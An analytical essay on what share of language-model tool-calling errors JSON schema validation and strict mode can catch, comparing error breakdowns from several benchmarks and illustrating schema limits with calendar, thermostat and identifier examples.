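Recording only the first error in each call usually overstates the share of errors a schema catches. The checker tests names and required arguments before it looks at any value, so a call with a missing duration and a wrong date is recorded only as missing the duration. Strict mode would fix the duration but not the date.

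The size of the effect depends on how often a call has both kinds of fault. Of watt-tool-70B's 717 calls without schema-catchable faults, 31 (about 4%) had a wrong value. If the other 33 calls had wrong values at the same rate, only one or two would still fail after a repair. But faults probably cluster on hard requests. If half of the 33 had a wrong value, perfect schema enforcement would fix only about 16 of the 66 failed calls, or 25%, instead of 50%.

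The opposite can happen as well, because the checker works through the arguments one at a time, in the order that the model wrote them, testing the type and then the value of each. Take this call:

```json
{"attendee": "Leo", "date": "2026-12-09", "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": "30"}
```

The date in the call is a day late, and the duration is a string. The checker reaches the date first, reports a value error and stops, although any schema validator would have rejected the call for its duration. If the model had written the duration first, the checker would have reported a type error.

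The choice of categories matters as much as their order. *Live API-Bench* (2025), which reuses BFCL's error script, labels invented function names separately from real but wrong ones, which helps here. But it puts wrong types and wrong values under a single label. Under that scheme, watt-tool-70B's 21 type errors would have been counted with its value errors, and only 12 of its 66 errors (18%) would have been identifiable as ones a schema catches.

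### Requests that need several calls at once

Some requests, such as booking separate meetings with Leo and Ana, need two or more independent calls in one reply. BFCL first counts the calls. If the number is right, it looks for a match for each reference call among the model's calls.

A schema for one call doesn't specify how many calls a request needs, so a wrong number of calls is a purely semantic error. An unmatched call could be either a schema error or a semantic one, because the checker's label records only that it found no match. The reason (a wrong name, type or value) appears only in the details under the label. Counting the labels alone therefore cannot show what share of errors a schema would catch.

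### Real web services in 29 languages

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,750 tasks that use real web services. These models are now old, but the test covers more commercial systems than BFCL's breakdown does.

Malformed output was rare among the better models. GPT-4o's replies matched the required JSON format 99.83% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 97.06%. The tool-calling model watt-tool-8B matched it only 5.53% of the time because it left out a required written reasoning step, yet it chose tools about as well as GPT-4o. A strict grammar would have made it write something in the reasoning field, but its calls were already largely sound.

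Zhang and Zhu divide the errors into two groups and scale each to 100%, so the percentages from the two groups cannot be combined into one share. Of GPT-4o's errors in choosing tools, 47% were invented tools, which a schema catches, and 50% were necessary tools that it failed to call. Invented tools made up 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tool-choice errors, 0.4% of DeepSeek-V3's and none of Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Of GPT-4o's argument errors, 54% were incorrect values, 21% were missing parameters and 25% were extra parameters.

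Missing and extra parameters together make up 46% of GPT-4o's argument errors, which suggests that a schema could catch up to that share. That is probably too high. Zhang and Zhu compare each argument with a reference answer, so a call that omits an optional parameter, or includes one that the reference leaves out, can count as an error while satisfying the schema. But some of the incorrect values may have had the wrong type, which a schema could also catch.

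Some of the percentages also appear to come from small samples. DeepSeek-R1's are all multiples of 1/24, as would happen if the analysis covered about two dozen argument errors.

### Spoken requests

Another way to isolate errors is to give a model the same request as both text and speech. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 examples from Confetti, a set of customer-service conversations, read aloud by six synthetic voices. They examined the cases in which a model made the right call from the text but the wrong one from the recording.

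| Model | Failures examined | Wrong decision about calling | Wrong tool | Missing or invalid arguments | Wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 229 | 25.8% | 11.8% | 5.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 254 | 37.4% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 329 | 30.4% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 39.5% |

A schema can catch the missing or invalid arguments, which come to about 12 calls for Gemini, 7 for GPT-Realtime and 48 for Qwen3-Omni, the only open-weight model of the three. Even if every "wrong tool" error were a call to an invented tool, which a schema could also catch, the share of errors caught would reach only 17%, 8% and 30%.

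These figures understate what a schema would catch in general. A model that habitually leaves out a required argument does so with text input too, and those cases are not counted. The remaining errors tend to be misheard names and numbers, which fit the schema. The result is more useful for adding a voice interface to an agent that already works with text, where stricter schemas would catch few of the new errors.

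Laskar and colleagues separately tested how accurately models decide when to call a tool. Qwen3-Omni was right in 92.7% of the cases that needed a call but only 43.9% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was right in 85.2% and 73.1%, respectively.

### The nearest thing to a frontier breakdown

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, comes closest to a breakdown of errors by type for frontier models. It tests five large models on 2,500 requests in Chinese that need one or more calls, and 500 that appear to need the available tool but do not. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a human-verified reference and assigned one error type. Three human reviewers agreed with 94% to 97% of its judgments in a sample of 300.

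The table gives errors as a percentage of the 2,500 requests that need a call. The last column divides missing arguments by all failures.

| Model | All failures | Missed call | Wrong date or time | Missing argument | Wrong value | Missing arguments as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 11% |
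| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.1 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.2 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 13% |

Of these error classes, a schema would plainly catch only missing arguments, and only when the argument is required. Including the needless calls on the other 500 requests lowers the share of errors a schema catches to between 9% and 12%. GPT-5.4 made a needless call on 33% of those requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19%.

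The failure rates are high partly because a fifth of the requests are so hard that no model got more than 10.8% of them right. When Xu and colleagues reweighted the test towards easy requests, Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate fell from 32.4% to 17.7%. The share of missing arguments changed much less, to between 7% and 15% across the five models.

The one-tenth figure could still be too low. The judge accepts equivalent number and type representations, so it can pass a call with `"30"` in place of 30 that a real validator could reject. An invented tool name would count as a missed call, because the judge matches tools by exact name. A call too garbled to read would also count as missed if the test software discarded it. Xu and colleagues also ran four of the five models on BFCL, where accuracy ranged from 68.6% to 74.9%, but did not publish the error types for that run.

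*TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much the best models have changed since early 2024. It counted errors per call on tasks that need about six calls each. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 never produced an invalid format, but about 7% of its calls had an argument of the wrong type, 6% had an invented argument name and 6% had an invented function name. Wrong argument values and missing required arguments, which the paper counted together, affected 6%. A schema check would have caught a good part of what this leading model got wrong within a call. By the same measure, the model's most common fault was making too few calls to finish the task, which no schema addresses.

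## What share a schema catches in multi-step agent work

An agent working through several steps can stop too early, repeat a call, carry the wrong result forward, or act when it should have asked a question. Tests of single calls do not record these failures, which can all occur without breaking a schema. On a benchmark modelled on real conversations, a schema check could catch between about 1% and 13% of each model's failures. The benchmark covered 16 models, the newest of them from 2025. In a synthetic test of long chains of calls, a schema check could catch less than 1% of faulty calls for six of seven models. Schema errors can still make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed, mainly when its tools have a form the model does not expect.

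### Conversations modelled on real users

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations with four tasks each. They took patterns of behaviour from real users' logs, generated conversations using about 1,600 public web services, and had human experts correct every tool call. The experts also made the simulated users' messages less tidy. In one conversation, the user asked about the weather in Beijing and then asked a full question about the weather in Shanghai. The experts shortened the second question to "How about Shanghai?", so the model has to infer from the earlier turn that the user is asking about the weather.

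A quarter of the 1,024 tasks need one call, a quarter need several, a quarter lack a detail that the assistant should ask for, and a quarter are conversation that needs no tool. For tasks with several calls, a program lists every legal order of calls, including parallel calls, and compares the model's calls with the list. A call that fits no legal order ends the attempt.

No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. Gemini 2.0 Thinking had the best result on individual tasks, at 61%. GPT-5 completed 46% of the tasks that need a single call and 34% of those that need several.

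Yu and colleagues give the study's nine error labels short names and illustrate them with examples. The table gives each label's percentage of a model's errors, with a judgement of whether a schema check could catch that kind of error.

| Label | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | xLAM-2-70B | Could a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 15.9 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 6.5 | No |
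| Wrong name / missing info | 13.1 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 30.7 | Only an undeclared name or a missing field |
| Wrong refusal | 6.9 | 11.2 | 3.8 | 17.1 | No |
| Redundant call | 31.7 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 4.4 | No |
| Call error | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 16.2 | Unclear |
| Early termination | 3.6 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 | No |
| Parameter type error | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Parameter hallucination | 10.7 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 5.1 | Only if it means an invented name |
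| Parameter value error | 6.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 12.6 | Only if the schema restricts the values |

The project's page, *WildToolBench* (2026), confirms that these are percentages of total errors. They also match whole numbers of failed tasks. For example, GPT-5 failed 521 tasks, and 7 is 1.34% of 521. Each failed task therefore seems to have exactly one error label.

The label "wrong refusal" apparently marks a tool call where the right response was plain text. For Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-4 and xLAM-2-70B, the number of wrong refusals equals the number of conversational tasks the model failed (50, 56, 87 and 90, respectively).

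### A lower and an upper bound

Type errors are the only labeled errors that a schema check would clearly catch. The share it would catch is therefore at least 1.1% to 3.5%, depending on the model, across the 16 models in the study's main error table. If "parameter hallucination" means that the model invented an argument name, a schema check would catch those errors too, and the range rises to between 5.0% and 13.4%.

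| Model | Failed tasks | Type errors | Parameter hallucinations | Lower bound | Upper bound | Largest possible gain in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 521 | 7 | 56 | 1.3% | 12.1% | 6.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 462 | 16 | 46 | 3.5% | 13.4% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 445 | 8 | 36 | 1.8% | 9.9% | 4.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 448 | 5 | 29 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 3.3 points |
| xLAM-2-70B | 525 | 9 | 27 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 3.5 points |
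| Hammer2.1-7B | 544 | 19 | 8 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 2.6 points |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the upper bound, on the assumption that every task with a schema error would have succeeded without the error. For GPT-5, perfect schema enforcement would then raise accuracy from 49.1% to 55.3%. Under the lower bound, it would add 0.7 points.

The true share is probably closer to the lower bound. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), which also puts several related tasks in one conversation, counts invented argument names and invented argument values separately. Across the ten models it lists, invented names made up 0% to 0.37% of errors and invented values 1.8% to 10.7%. Invented values were at least ten times as common in every model. If GPT-4o's 46 hallucinations on WildToolBench split between names and values in the same proportion as on *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, about one was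 an invented name, and the share a schema could catch would be 3.7%.

The term does not have a settled meaning, however. EvalScope's *Evaluating in the Wild*, a guide to testing models as agents, uses "parameter hallucination" for missing required fields and wrong types. Yu and colleagues describe an automatic check for parameter hallucination in the conversations they used to build the benchmark. A program can detect an undeclared name much more easily than an invented value, so the use of an automatic check favours the upper bound.

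Both bounds assume that no errors under the other seven labels are schema violations. But "wrong name / missing info" could include some, such as an undeclared tool or an omitted field, and so could "call error". If every error under those two labels were a schema violation, Claude Sonnet 4's share would reach 42%. That is unlikely, because Yu and colleagues interpret "wrong name" as choosing the wrong tool.

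Errors labelled "refusal" may also include syntactic failures for some models. Llama-3.3-70B got about 90% of its items right in the Berkeley benchmark's single-call test, but it completed only 3.5% of WildToolBench's single-call tasks, and 62% of its errors were refusals. A model that competent is unlikely to refuse so often, so the test software may have failed to recognise its calls and treated them as prose. Yu and colleagues also capped responses at 512 new tokens for the models they ran themselves, which could cut a call short after long reasoning.

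Even with these doubts, the share is much lower than in single-call tests. xLAM-2-70B's was 43% on the Berkeley benchmark and is at most 7% here, unless some violations are counted under other labels. One reason is that in half of the WildToolBench tasks the model should ask a question or reply without a tool, and it can fail these by making a call with valid arguments. This explains only part of the drop, because even if every type error and hallucination occurred on the tasks that do need a call, the upper bound for the six models in the table would be only 8% to 25% of the failures on those tasks.

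A strict schema could make tasks harder when the user leaves out a necessary detail and the model should ask for it. GPT-5 did so successfully in 32% of such tasks and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, in 52%. Without strict mode, a model might send an incomplete call, receive an error that names the missing field, and then ask the user. Strict mode prevents the incomplete call, so the model never receives that error.

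### Values that a later call depends on

Many tasks require the agent to pass one tool's result to the next. To reserve a taxi for one hour after a sightseeing tour ends, an agent must first find the hotel, search for tours near it, and choose one that is available. Each call can be well formed and still use the wrong location or time.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) isolated this problem with FuncBenchGen, a generator of artificial tasks. The model receives a few known values, one target value to find, and a list of functions with random names such as `func_yep`. Every value is a random three-digit number. Each function returns one output, which other functions may need as input. Some of the functions are irrelevant, and the model has to work out the order of calls from the types of the inputs and outputs. A function returns the right number only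 if all its inputs are right. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no error message, as a real service might return a plausible result for a mistaken query.

GPT-5 found the target in 72.5% of runs that needed 5 calls, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. For each call, the software that ran the functions checked, in order, whether the function existed, whether the number of inputs was right, whether the model could already know the values, and whether the values were correct. It recorded the first check that a call failed.

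| First test failed | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function does not exist | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong number of inputs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Value not yet known | 79.6% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 81.3% |
| Known but incorrect value | 20.4% | 33.2% | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Faulty calls | 6,054 | 13,180 | 5,756 | 235 |

A schema check could catch the errors in the first two rows. Across all seven models, these errors account for about 160 of the 46,854 faulty calls, or 0.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly all of those 160. By far the most common fault was calling a function before obtaining the values it needs. A schema check can miss this fault because a field that accepts an integer will accept any three-digit number, whether or not an earlier call returned it.

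In one failed run, GPT-5 needed the output of a function called `func_hoj`, which it had obtained in its fifth call. In its ninth call, it instead used the output of an irrelevant function, a number of the same type.

Schema violations are unusually rare in this test because its functions take short, flat lists of inputs, without the nested objects or long lists of permitted values that trouble models in real tools. The 0.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share for an ordinary agent. It does show that models can follow schemas almost perfectly and still fail most of their longer tasks.

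Changing what the tools return helped more than stricter checking could have. Maekawa and colleagues made every function repeat all the values the model had obtained so far, including wrong ones. On tasks that need five calls and may include irrelevant functions that fit the chain, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 got slightly better or worse.

### Failures after a correct call

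An agent can also make a mistake after the tool has returned the right answer. Suppose Leo is busy at 10:00, so the calendar tool books the meeting for 11:00 and reports the new time. If the assistant then tells the user that the meeting is at 10:00, the user gets the wrong information even though the call was valid and the tool worked.

ToolFailBench gives each response a single label, and two of its labels apply to this stage. "Result-Ignore" covers answers that disregard what the tool returned, and "Output-Fabrication" covers invented tool output. Its 1,000 tasks come from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools return values that a model would not guess, which makes it possible to detect when a model relies on its own knowledge instead. Other tasks provide the same tools but don't require them.

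The best of 19 models used tools cleanly in 86.33% of cases. Its other results fall under the two labels above, needless calls, or skipped calls. Only the last of these can include a malformed call. Most models did not call tools they didn't need, but the Llama-3.1 models tended to call a tool whatever the question.

### Does removing schema violations raise task success?

Removing even a small number of schema violations could raise success by more than their share of failures suggests, because one rejected call can derail everything that follows it. Experiments that change the interface but keep the tasks the same can test this directly.

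In the smallest such experiment, a pilot by Sigdel and Baral, replacing prose descriptions of the tools with schemas reduced invalid calls and increased semantically wrong ones, while success stayed at zero. The test program compared a call with the acceptable sequences for its task only if the call was valid, so the increase does not show that schemas led the model to worse choices.

Sigdel and Baral also tried a third version, which kept the schemas and replied to each invalid call with a structured message about the faulty field. The average numbers of invalid and semantically wrong calls were the same as with schemas alone. Allowing up to 12 steps instead of 3 gave the model more opportunities to make both types of error, and it still solved no tasks. Because the model never succeeded under any condition, the pilot cannot show whether fewer invalid calls would help a model capable of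 the tasks.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, ran a much larger experiment with models that can do the work. They took 168 simulated operations, such as setting a thermostat or scheduling an event, and described them to the model in up to 32 equivalent ways. In one version, called "fully merged", all the functions in a domain become a single tool. Applied to the calendar, it would require a call like this:

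```json
{
  "name": "execute",
  "arguments": {
    "operation": "create_calendar_event",
    "create_calendar_event::attendee": "Leo",
    "create_calendar_event::date": "2026-12-08",
    "create_calendar_event::start_time": "10:00",
    "create_calendar_event::duration_minutes": 30
  }
}
```

A model that calls `create_calendar_event` directly has chosen the right action with the right arguments, but the call violates the schema because no tool has that name. Liu and colleagues call this a schema-form failure. To measure how much these failures reduce success, they ran the tasks twice. In the first run, the software rejected each invalid call and returned an error so the model could try again. In the second, it converted each invalid call into the evidently intended action and carried it out. The difference in success between the two runs is the schema-form gap.

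The gap was by far the largest for fully merged tools, where the Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models kept calling the original functions by name. It also accounted for nearly all of the success that Llama-3.1-8B lost when the researchers split a tool into several, each covering a different numeric range. In most of the episodes recovered in the second run, the model had received an error, failed to correct its call and got stuck. So removing the schema errors did let these models complete more tasks.

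The two newer Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B showed almost no gap under any description, but they could still fail badly when the tools changed. Gemma-4-12B got stuck in loops on merged tools. The Qwen3.5 models, which normally did well, succeeded on only 20% to 25% of tasks when a fully merged tool wrapped its arguments in a nested object. So these models' trouble with unfamiliar interfaces comes mostly from something other than putting the right content in the wrong form.

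The researchers also tried to prevent violations in Qwen3-4B. They constrained the model's first call to fit the schema, and compared this with adding one sentence to the prompt explaining how to call the tools and with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tool descriptions.

| Description of the tools | Success with no remedy | Constrained first call | One-sentence instruction | Reinforcement learning |
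|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original functions | 77% | 0 points | not tested | +4 points |
| All functions merged into one | 36% | +29 points | +28 points | +43 points |
| Open a transaction, write each field, commit | 28% | −11 points | +6 points | +34 points |
| Look up a reference, then pass it | 77% | +7 points | +3 points | +11 points |
| List the available methods, then invoke one | 7% | +2 points | +45 points | +68 points |

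Constraining the first call changed success by between −4 and +1 points on the seven other descriptions. It made a large difference only for the merged tool, where the model tended to use the original names, which conflicted with the schema. A one-sentence instruction worked about as well there.

In the version in the last row, the schema accepts any object as the arguments, so enforcing it can catch little. A developer can create this limit without noticing. The model has to list the methods to learn what the fields are, and most failures were silent, with the right function running on wrong values.

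These numbers come from a small model, and the constraint covered only its first call. Strict mode on every call might help more in long tasks. The programmer Armin Ronacher's experience with Claude Opus 4.8 shows that even when a stronger model produces the right edit, the call can fail because of a stray field.

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the test on existing benchmarks, including the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, and MCP-Atlas, which uses tools from real MCP servers. For Qwen3.5-27B, merging all the functions reduced success on the retail tasks by 30 points. On MCP-Atlas and two other benchmarks, the most damaging descriptions reduced it by 26 to 67 points. The software dropped invalid calls without telling the model, so the losses are probably larger than they would be if the model could see its errors and correct them. The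 results do not separate schema violations from other mistakes.

In September 2026, the researchers ran two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on the simulated operations. For both models, success varied by 32 points between equivalent descriptions. They did worst when a description exposed all the functions of all 12 domains at once, and they handled descriptions that spread one action over several calls better than most open models did. Tool design can evidently matter a great deal even for current models, in ways a validator does not address.

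### Why counts from different studies disagree

Every share has a denominator, and the studies above use different ones. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with the following results:

- 20 calls break the schema. The agent reads the errors and corrects 18 of the calls, so 2 tasks fail.
- 10 valid calls fail when the tool runs, for example because a file does not exist. The agent recovers from 8 of them, so 2 tasks fail.
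- 10 valid calls do the wrong thing without any error, and all 10 tasks fail.
- In 6 tasks the agent never makes a call that it needs, and all 6 fail.

| What the count includes | Schema violations | All failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the server's log | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Faulty calls | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Faulty calls and missing calls | 20 | 46 | 43% |
| Failed tasks | 2 | 20 | 10% |

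All four figures describe the same agent. The server's log gives the highest share because it records no error when a wrong call succeeds. The share of failed tasks is the lowest because most schema violations are easy to repair. Perfect strict mode would save this agent 20 retries but raise its success rate only from 80% to 82%. The share of calls is therefore the figure to use for reducing cost and delay, while the share of failed tasks is the one to use for raising the success rate.

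Searching logs for the word "error" can also overcount failures. *TOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with documents and media, has a category for log entries that contain the word although the agent did nothing wrong. A successful reply may include the field `"error": null`, or a file name may contain the word. If 20 successful calls in the example returned such a field, the search would find 50 entries, and the share of schema violations would appear to fall from 67% to 40%.

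*TOBench* also separates errors that a log might group together. It classes a request for page 40 of a 12-page document as a range error, which a schema would miss, and a negative interval between video frames as a type error, which a schema that sets a minimum value would catch.

Maekawa and colleagues' results show how a count of faulty calls can mislead. GPT-5-mini made 13,180 faulty calls, about 56 times as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 235, but Flash succeeded only about twice as often. In failed runs, Flash stopped after little more than one call on average, while GPT-5-mini made between 8 and 23, depending on the length of the task. Stopping early adds no faulty calls, so the count omits most of what went wrong with Flash. A persistent model can add many errors to the total in a single failed run.

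| Study | What one entry in the count represents | What follows a schema violation | Are missing calls counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | A failed task | The attempt ends | Yes |
| Maekawa and colleagues | A faulty call | The run can continue | No |
| Liu and colleagues | A failed task | The model receives an error and can retry | Yes |
| Sigdel and Baral | A faulty call, averaged over runs | The model receives an error and can retry | No |

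WildToolBench ends an attempt when a call violates the schema. A typical agent would see the error and probably correct at least some of the calls. Even the small share of failures that Yu and colleagues attribute to type errors may therefore overstate how many tasks would fail because of such errors in practice.

Aident's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* recommends that operators of agents measure five things separately, each with its own denominator: whether the agent chose the right action or correctly chose none, whether the arguments were right, whether the action completed, whether the agent used the result faithfully, and whether the user's task succeeded. The company warns that the execution success rate can rise while the quality of the work falls, if the agent calls the wrong action more confidently.

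Aident's second measure combines whether the arguments were valid with whether they were semantically correct, but the schema-catchable share has to keep the two apart. An operator who wants to know what stricter schemas would achieve should record the validator's result for each call by itself, along with whether the agent recovered and whether the task succeeded. The same records can then be used to calculate the share of faulty calls and the share of failed tasks.

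## Why a call can satisfy its schema and still be wrong

A developer writes a tool's schema before any user has asked for anything. Whether a call is right depends on the request, the conversation so far and the state of the calendar, database or screen at that moment. Let $c$ stand for all of that context, $R(c)$ for the set of calls that are right in it, and $S$ for the set of calls that the schema allows. A schema that never blocks a right call must allow every call that is right in at least one context:

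$$
S \supseteq \bigcup_{c} R(c)
$$

Even the tightest schema of this kind excludes only calls that are wrong in every context. The 180-minute call in Ray's experiment was wrong for a 30-minute meeting, but the same call would be right for a three-hour workshop. A validator that has only the call and the schema can't distinguish the two cases. This would be true even if JSON Schema could express any rule about the text of a call, because the information needed to tell them apart isn't in the text.

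Developers can work around the limit by having their software rebuild the schema during the conversation to reflect some of the context, or by accepting a schema that blocks some correct calls. The benefits and drawbacks of each approach depend on the kind of mistake.

### Wrong values of the right type

A maximum length for meetings still allows many wrong durations. A list of permitted values allows fewer:

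```json
"duration_minutes": {"type": "integer", "enum": [15, 30, 60, 180]}
```

If a user wants 30 minutes, only three of these values are wrong, but the model can still write `180`. Users can also no longer book 45 minutes.

Lists of allowed values work better when the model has the right value but writes it in the wrong form. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search tool whose `region` field takes abbreviations. If a user asks for suggestions for Australia and the model writes "Australia", the tool fails, and a list of country codes would have rejected the call. If the model writes "US", the call passes the list check and the tool returns results for the wrong country without any error.

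Lists also have to stay short. OpenAI caps a single list of more than 250 strings at 15,000 characters in total. A list of country codes fits easily, but a list of a company's customers may not.

### Identifiers that belong to something else

Many tools take identifiers that are plain strings:

```json
"event_id": {"type": "string"},
"user_id": {"type": "string"}
```

The call `{"event_id": "20517", "user_id": "8841"}` is valid even if the model has swapped the two numbers. A developer can prevent the swap by giving each kind of identifier its own form, such as `evt_8841` and `usr_20517`, and a pattern to match, much like using separate types in a programming language. The developer must either control how the identifiers look or add a layer that translates them. This method doesn't help distinguish Leo's Monday meeting from his Tuesday one.

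In one of Xiong and colleagues' cases, a user wanted the first three articles on dark matter from a paper archive. The model filled the optional list of article identifiers with "0,1,2,3". The tool rejected the format, and the model sent the same list again and then gave up. A schema pattern for the identifier format would have stopped that call. If the model had invented identifiers in the proper format, the pattern would have accepted them, and the tool might have returned real papers on another subject.

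The stronger remedy is to generate the list of allowed values at run time. After a search returns three meetings, the application rebuilds the schema so that `event_id` must be one of their three IDs. This would also have stopped a failure reported in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which AppAgent, a program that operates a phone, issued a tap on element 70 when the screen had only 66 detected elements.

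Strict mode makes it harder to use lists of allowed values built at run time. Anthropic discards the compiled grammar whenever the schema's structure or the set of tools changes, so an agent that changes its lists at every step triggers a new compilation each time. Anthropic also forbids protected health information in schemas, including in lists of allowed values, because it stores compiled schemas with weaker protection than messages. A hospital's assistant therefore can't constrain a field to the names of today's patients. Anthropic also advises against listing values that differ only in capitalization, but some systems have identifiers that differ only in this way.

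Sometimes a correct identifier no longer refers to the intended target. Shao and colleagues describe UI-TARS-desktop, an agent that operates a desktop through screenshots, trying to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked where the send button was, but its own status window covered that spot and received the click, so the message was never sent. Both coordinates were numbers within the screen, and the call doesn't include which window is on top.

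### Fields that conflict with each other

Two values can each be valid on their own but not together. Another user in Xiong and colleagues' study asked for the top five queries related to "Bitcoin" worldwide. The model first set `region` to "world", which the tool did not support, and then to "COUNTRY". The tool returned an error stating that the chosen `data_type` did not support the `region` field. The model tried "US", failed again and apologised to the user. It should probably have left `region` out.

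A schema can express this rule by describing each legal combination as a separate object. A simplified version, with invented values, looks like this:

```json
"search": {"anyOf": [
  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "query": {"type": "string"},
     "data_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["related_queries"]}},
   "required": ["query", "data_type"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
  {"type": "object",
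   "properties": {
     "query": {"type": "string"},
     "data_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["map"]},
     "region": {"type": "string", "enum": ["country", "city"]}},
   "required": ["query", "data_type", "region"],
   "additionalProperties": false}
]}
```

Once the model has written `related_queries`, it cannot add a region. However, the schema can become large, because three independent yes-or-no conditions on one object need up to eight variants. Anthropic also limits union types in strict mode. OpenAI does not accept `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, so the example has an outer `search` field.

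JSON Schema cannot catch some conflicts because it has no keyword for comparing the values of two fields. For example, it cannot require an end time to come after a start time. The developer can often prevent such a conflict by choosing different fields. The calendar tool takes a start time and a duration instead of an end time, so a call cannot describe a meeting that ends before it begins.

Studies that classify failures do not always separate these conflicts from plain schema violations. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a method for analysing agents' failures, puts "incompatible parameter combinations" in the same class as missing parameters and wrong types. Its judge can use the tool's response as well as the call and its specification, and in the Bitcoin case the rule first appeared in that response.

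### Units, dates and defaults

A user in London types "08/12/2026", meaning 8 December, and the model writes `"date": "2026-08-12"`. The date matches the pattern in the calendar tool's schema, but the pattern only checks the format, so it doesn't catch that the model read the day as the month.

Units are easier to protect. Suppose a home thermostat takes a number and a unit:

```json
{"temperature": 20, "unit": "fahrenheit"}
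```

If a call sets a thermostat to 20 with the unit Fahrenheit, each field is valid alone, but 20 °F is well below freezing. If the schema allows 5 to 35 with Celsius and 41 to 95 with Fahrenheit, any sensible Celsius setting sent with the wrong unit fails the check, because the ranges do not overlap. A schema can catch this error because the call is wrong in every context where the thermostat will be used. Anthropic's strict mode cannot enforce the ranges, so an ordinary validator has to.

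Optional parameters can cause mistakes that are harder to notice. Xiong and colleagues describe a user who wanted ideas for jobs in the tech industry. The model added `"gl": "us"`, which restricted the search to the United States, although the user hadn't named a country. Another user asked about the likely gender of someone called Alex "from the United States", and the model sent only the name. Making the country compulsory would fix the second call, but every other call would then need a country too.

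To reduce a schema's complexity, Anthropic suggests making an optional parameter required if it has a reasonable default, and having Claude supply the default explicitly. A default in the tool's code is the same every time, but one that the model writes can vary with the conversation, so a call can satisfy the schema and still have the wrong value.

A default can also override a requested value after every check has passed. autoMate, one of the programs in Shao and colleagues' study, replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with a system value of 500 between the call and the mouse action.

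Developers explain most of these conventions in text. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. Developers can also give Anthropic's models example inputs, which take roughly 20 to 200 tokens each and can show the model when to include an optional field. The model may still ignore this guidance, and a schema validator does not check calls against the descriptions. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tools, has an optional check in which a language model reads them.

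Adding fields to make the meaning explicit may introduce errors of its own. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to write test scenarios, including the expected tool calls, from the specifications of seven sets of tools, and a second model to score them. Across 222 tools, calls tended to score lower when the tool had more parameters (a correlation of −0.29) or a larger share of optional ones (−0.30). Wrong values were the main fault in imperfect scenarios. The correlations are modest, and tools with many parameters also tend to do harder jobs, so the parameters may not be the cause.

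### Values the agent does not have yet

The user says "Invite Leo", and the tool needs an address:

```json
"attendee_email": {"type": "string", "format": "email"}
```

If the agent has not looked up Leo's address, it can still write `leo@example.com`, which is well-formed. In strict mode, the `format` keyword makes the problem worse because it prevents the model from writing "Leo" or "unknown", which would at least have made the tool fail. Allowing `null` lets the model indicate that it doesn't know the address, but doesn't force it to.

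A schema pattern can catch crude placeholders. One web agent in Shao and colleagues' study submitted the literal text `<CAPTCHA_TEXT>` as the answer to a CAPTCHA. A pattern that forbids angle brackets would have blocked that answer, but not an invented string of letters.

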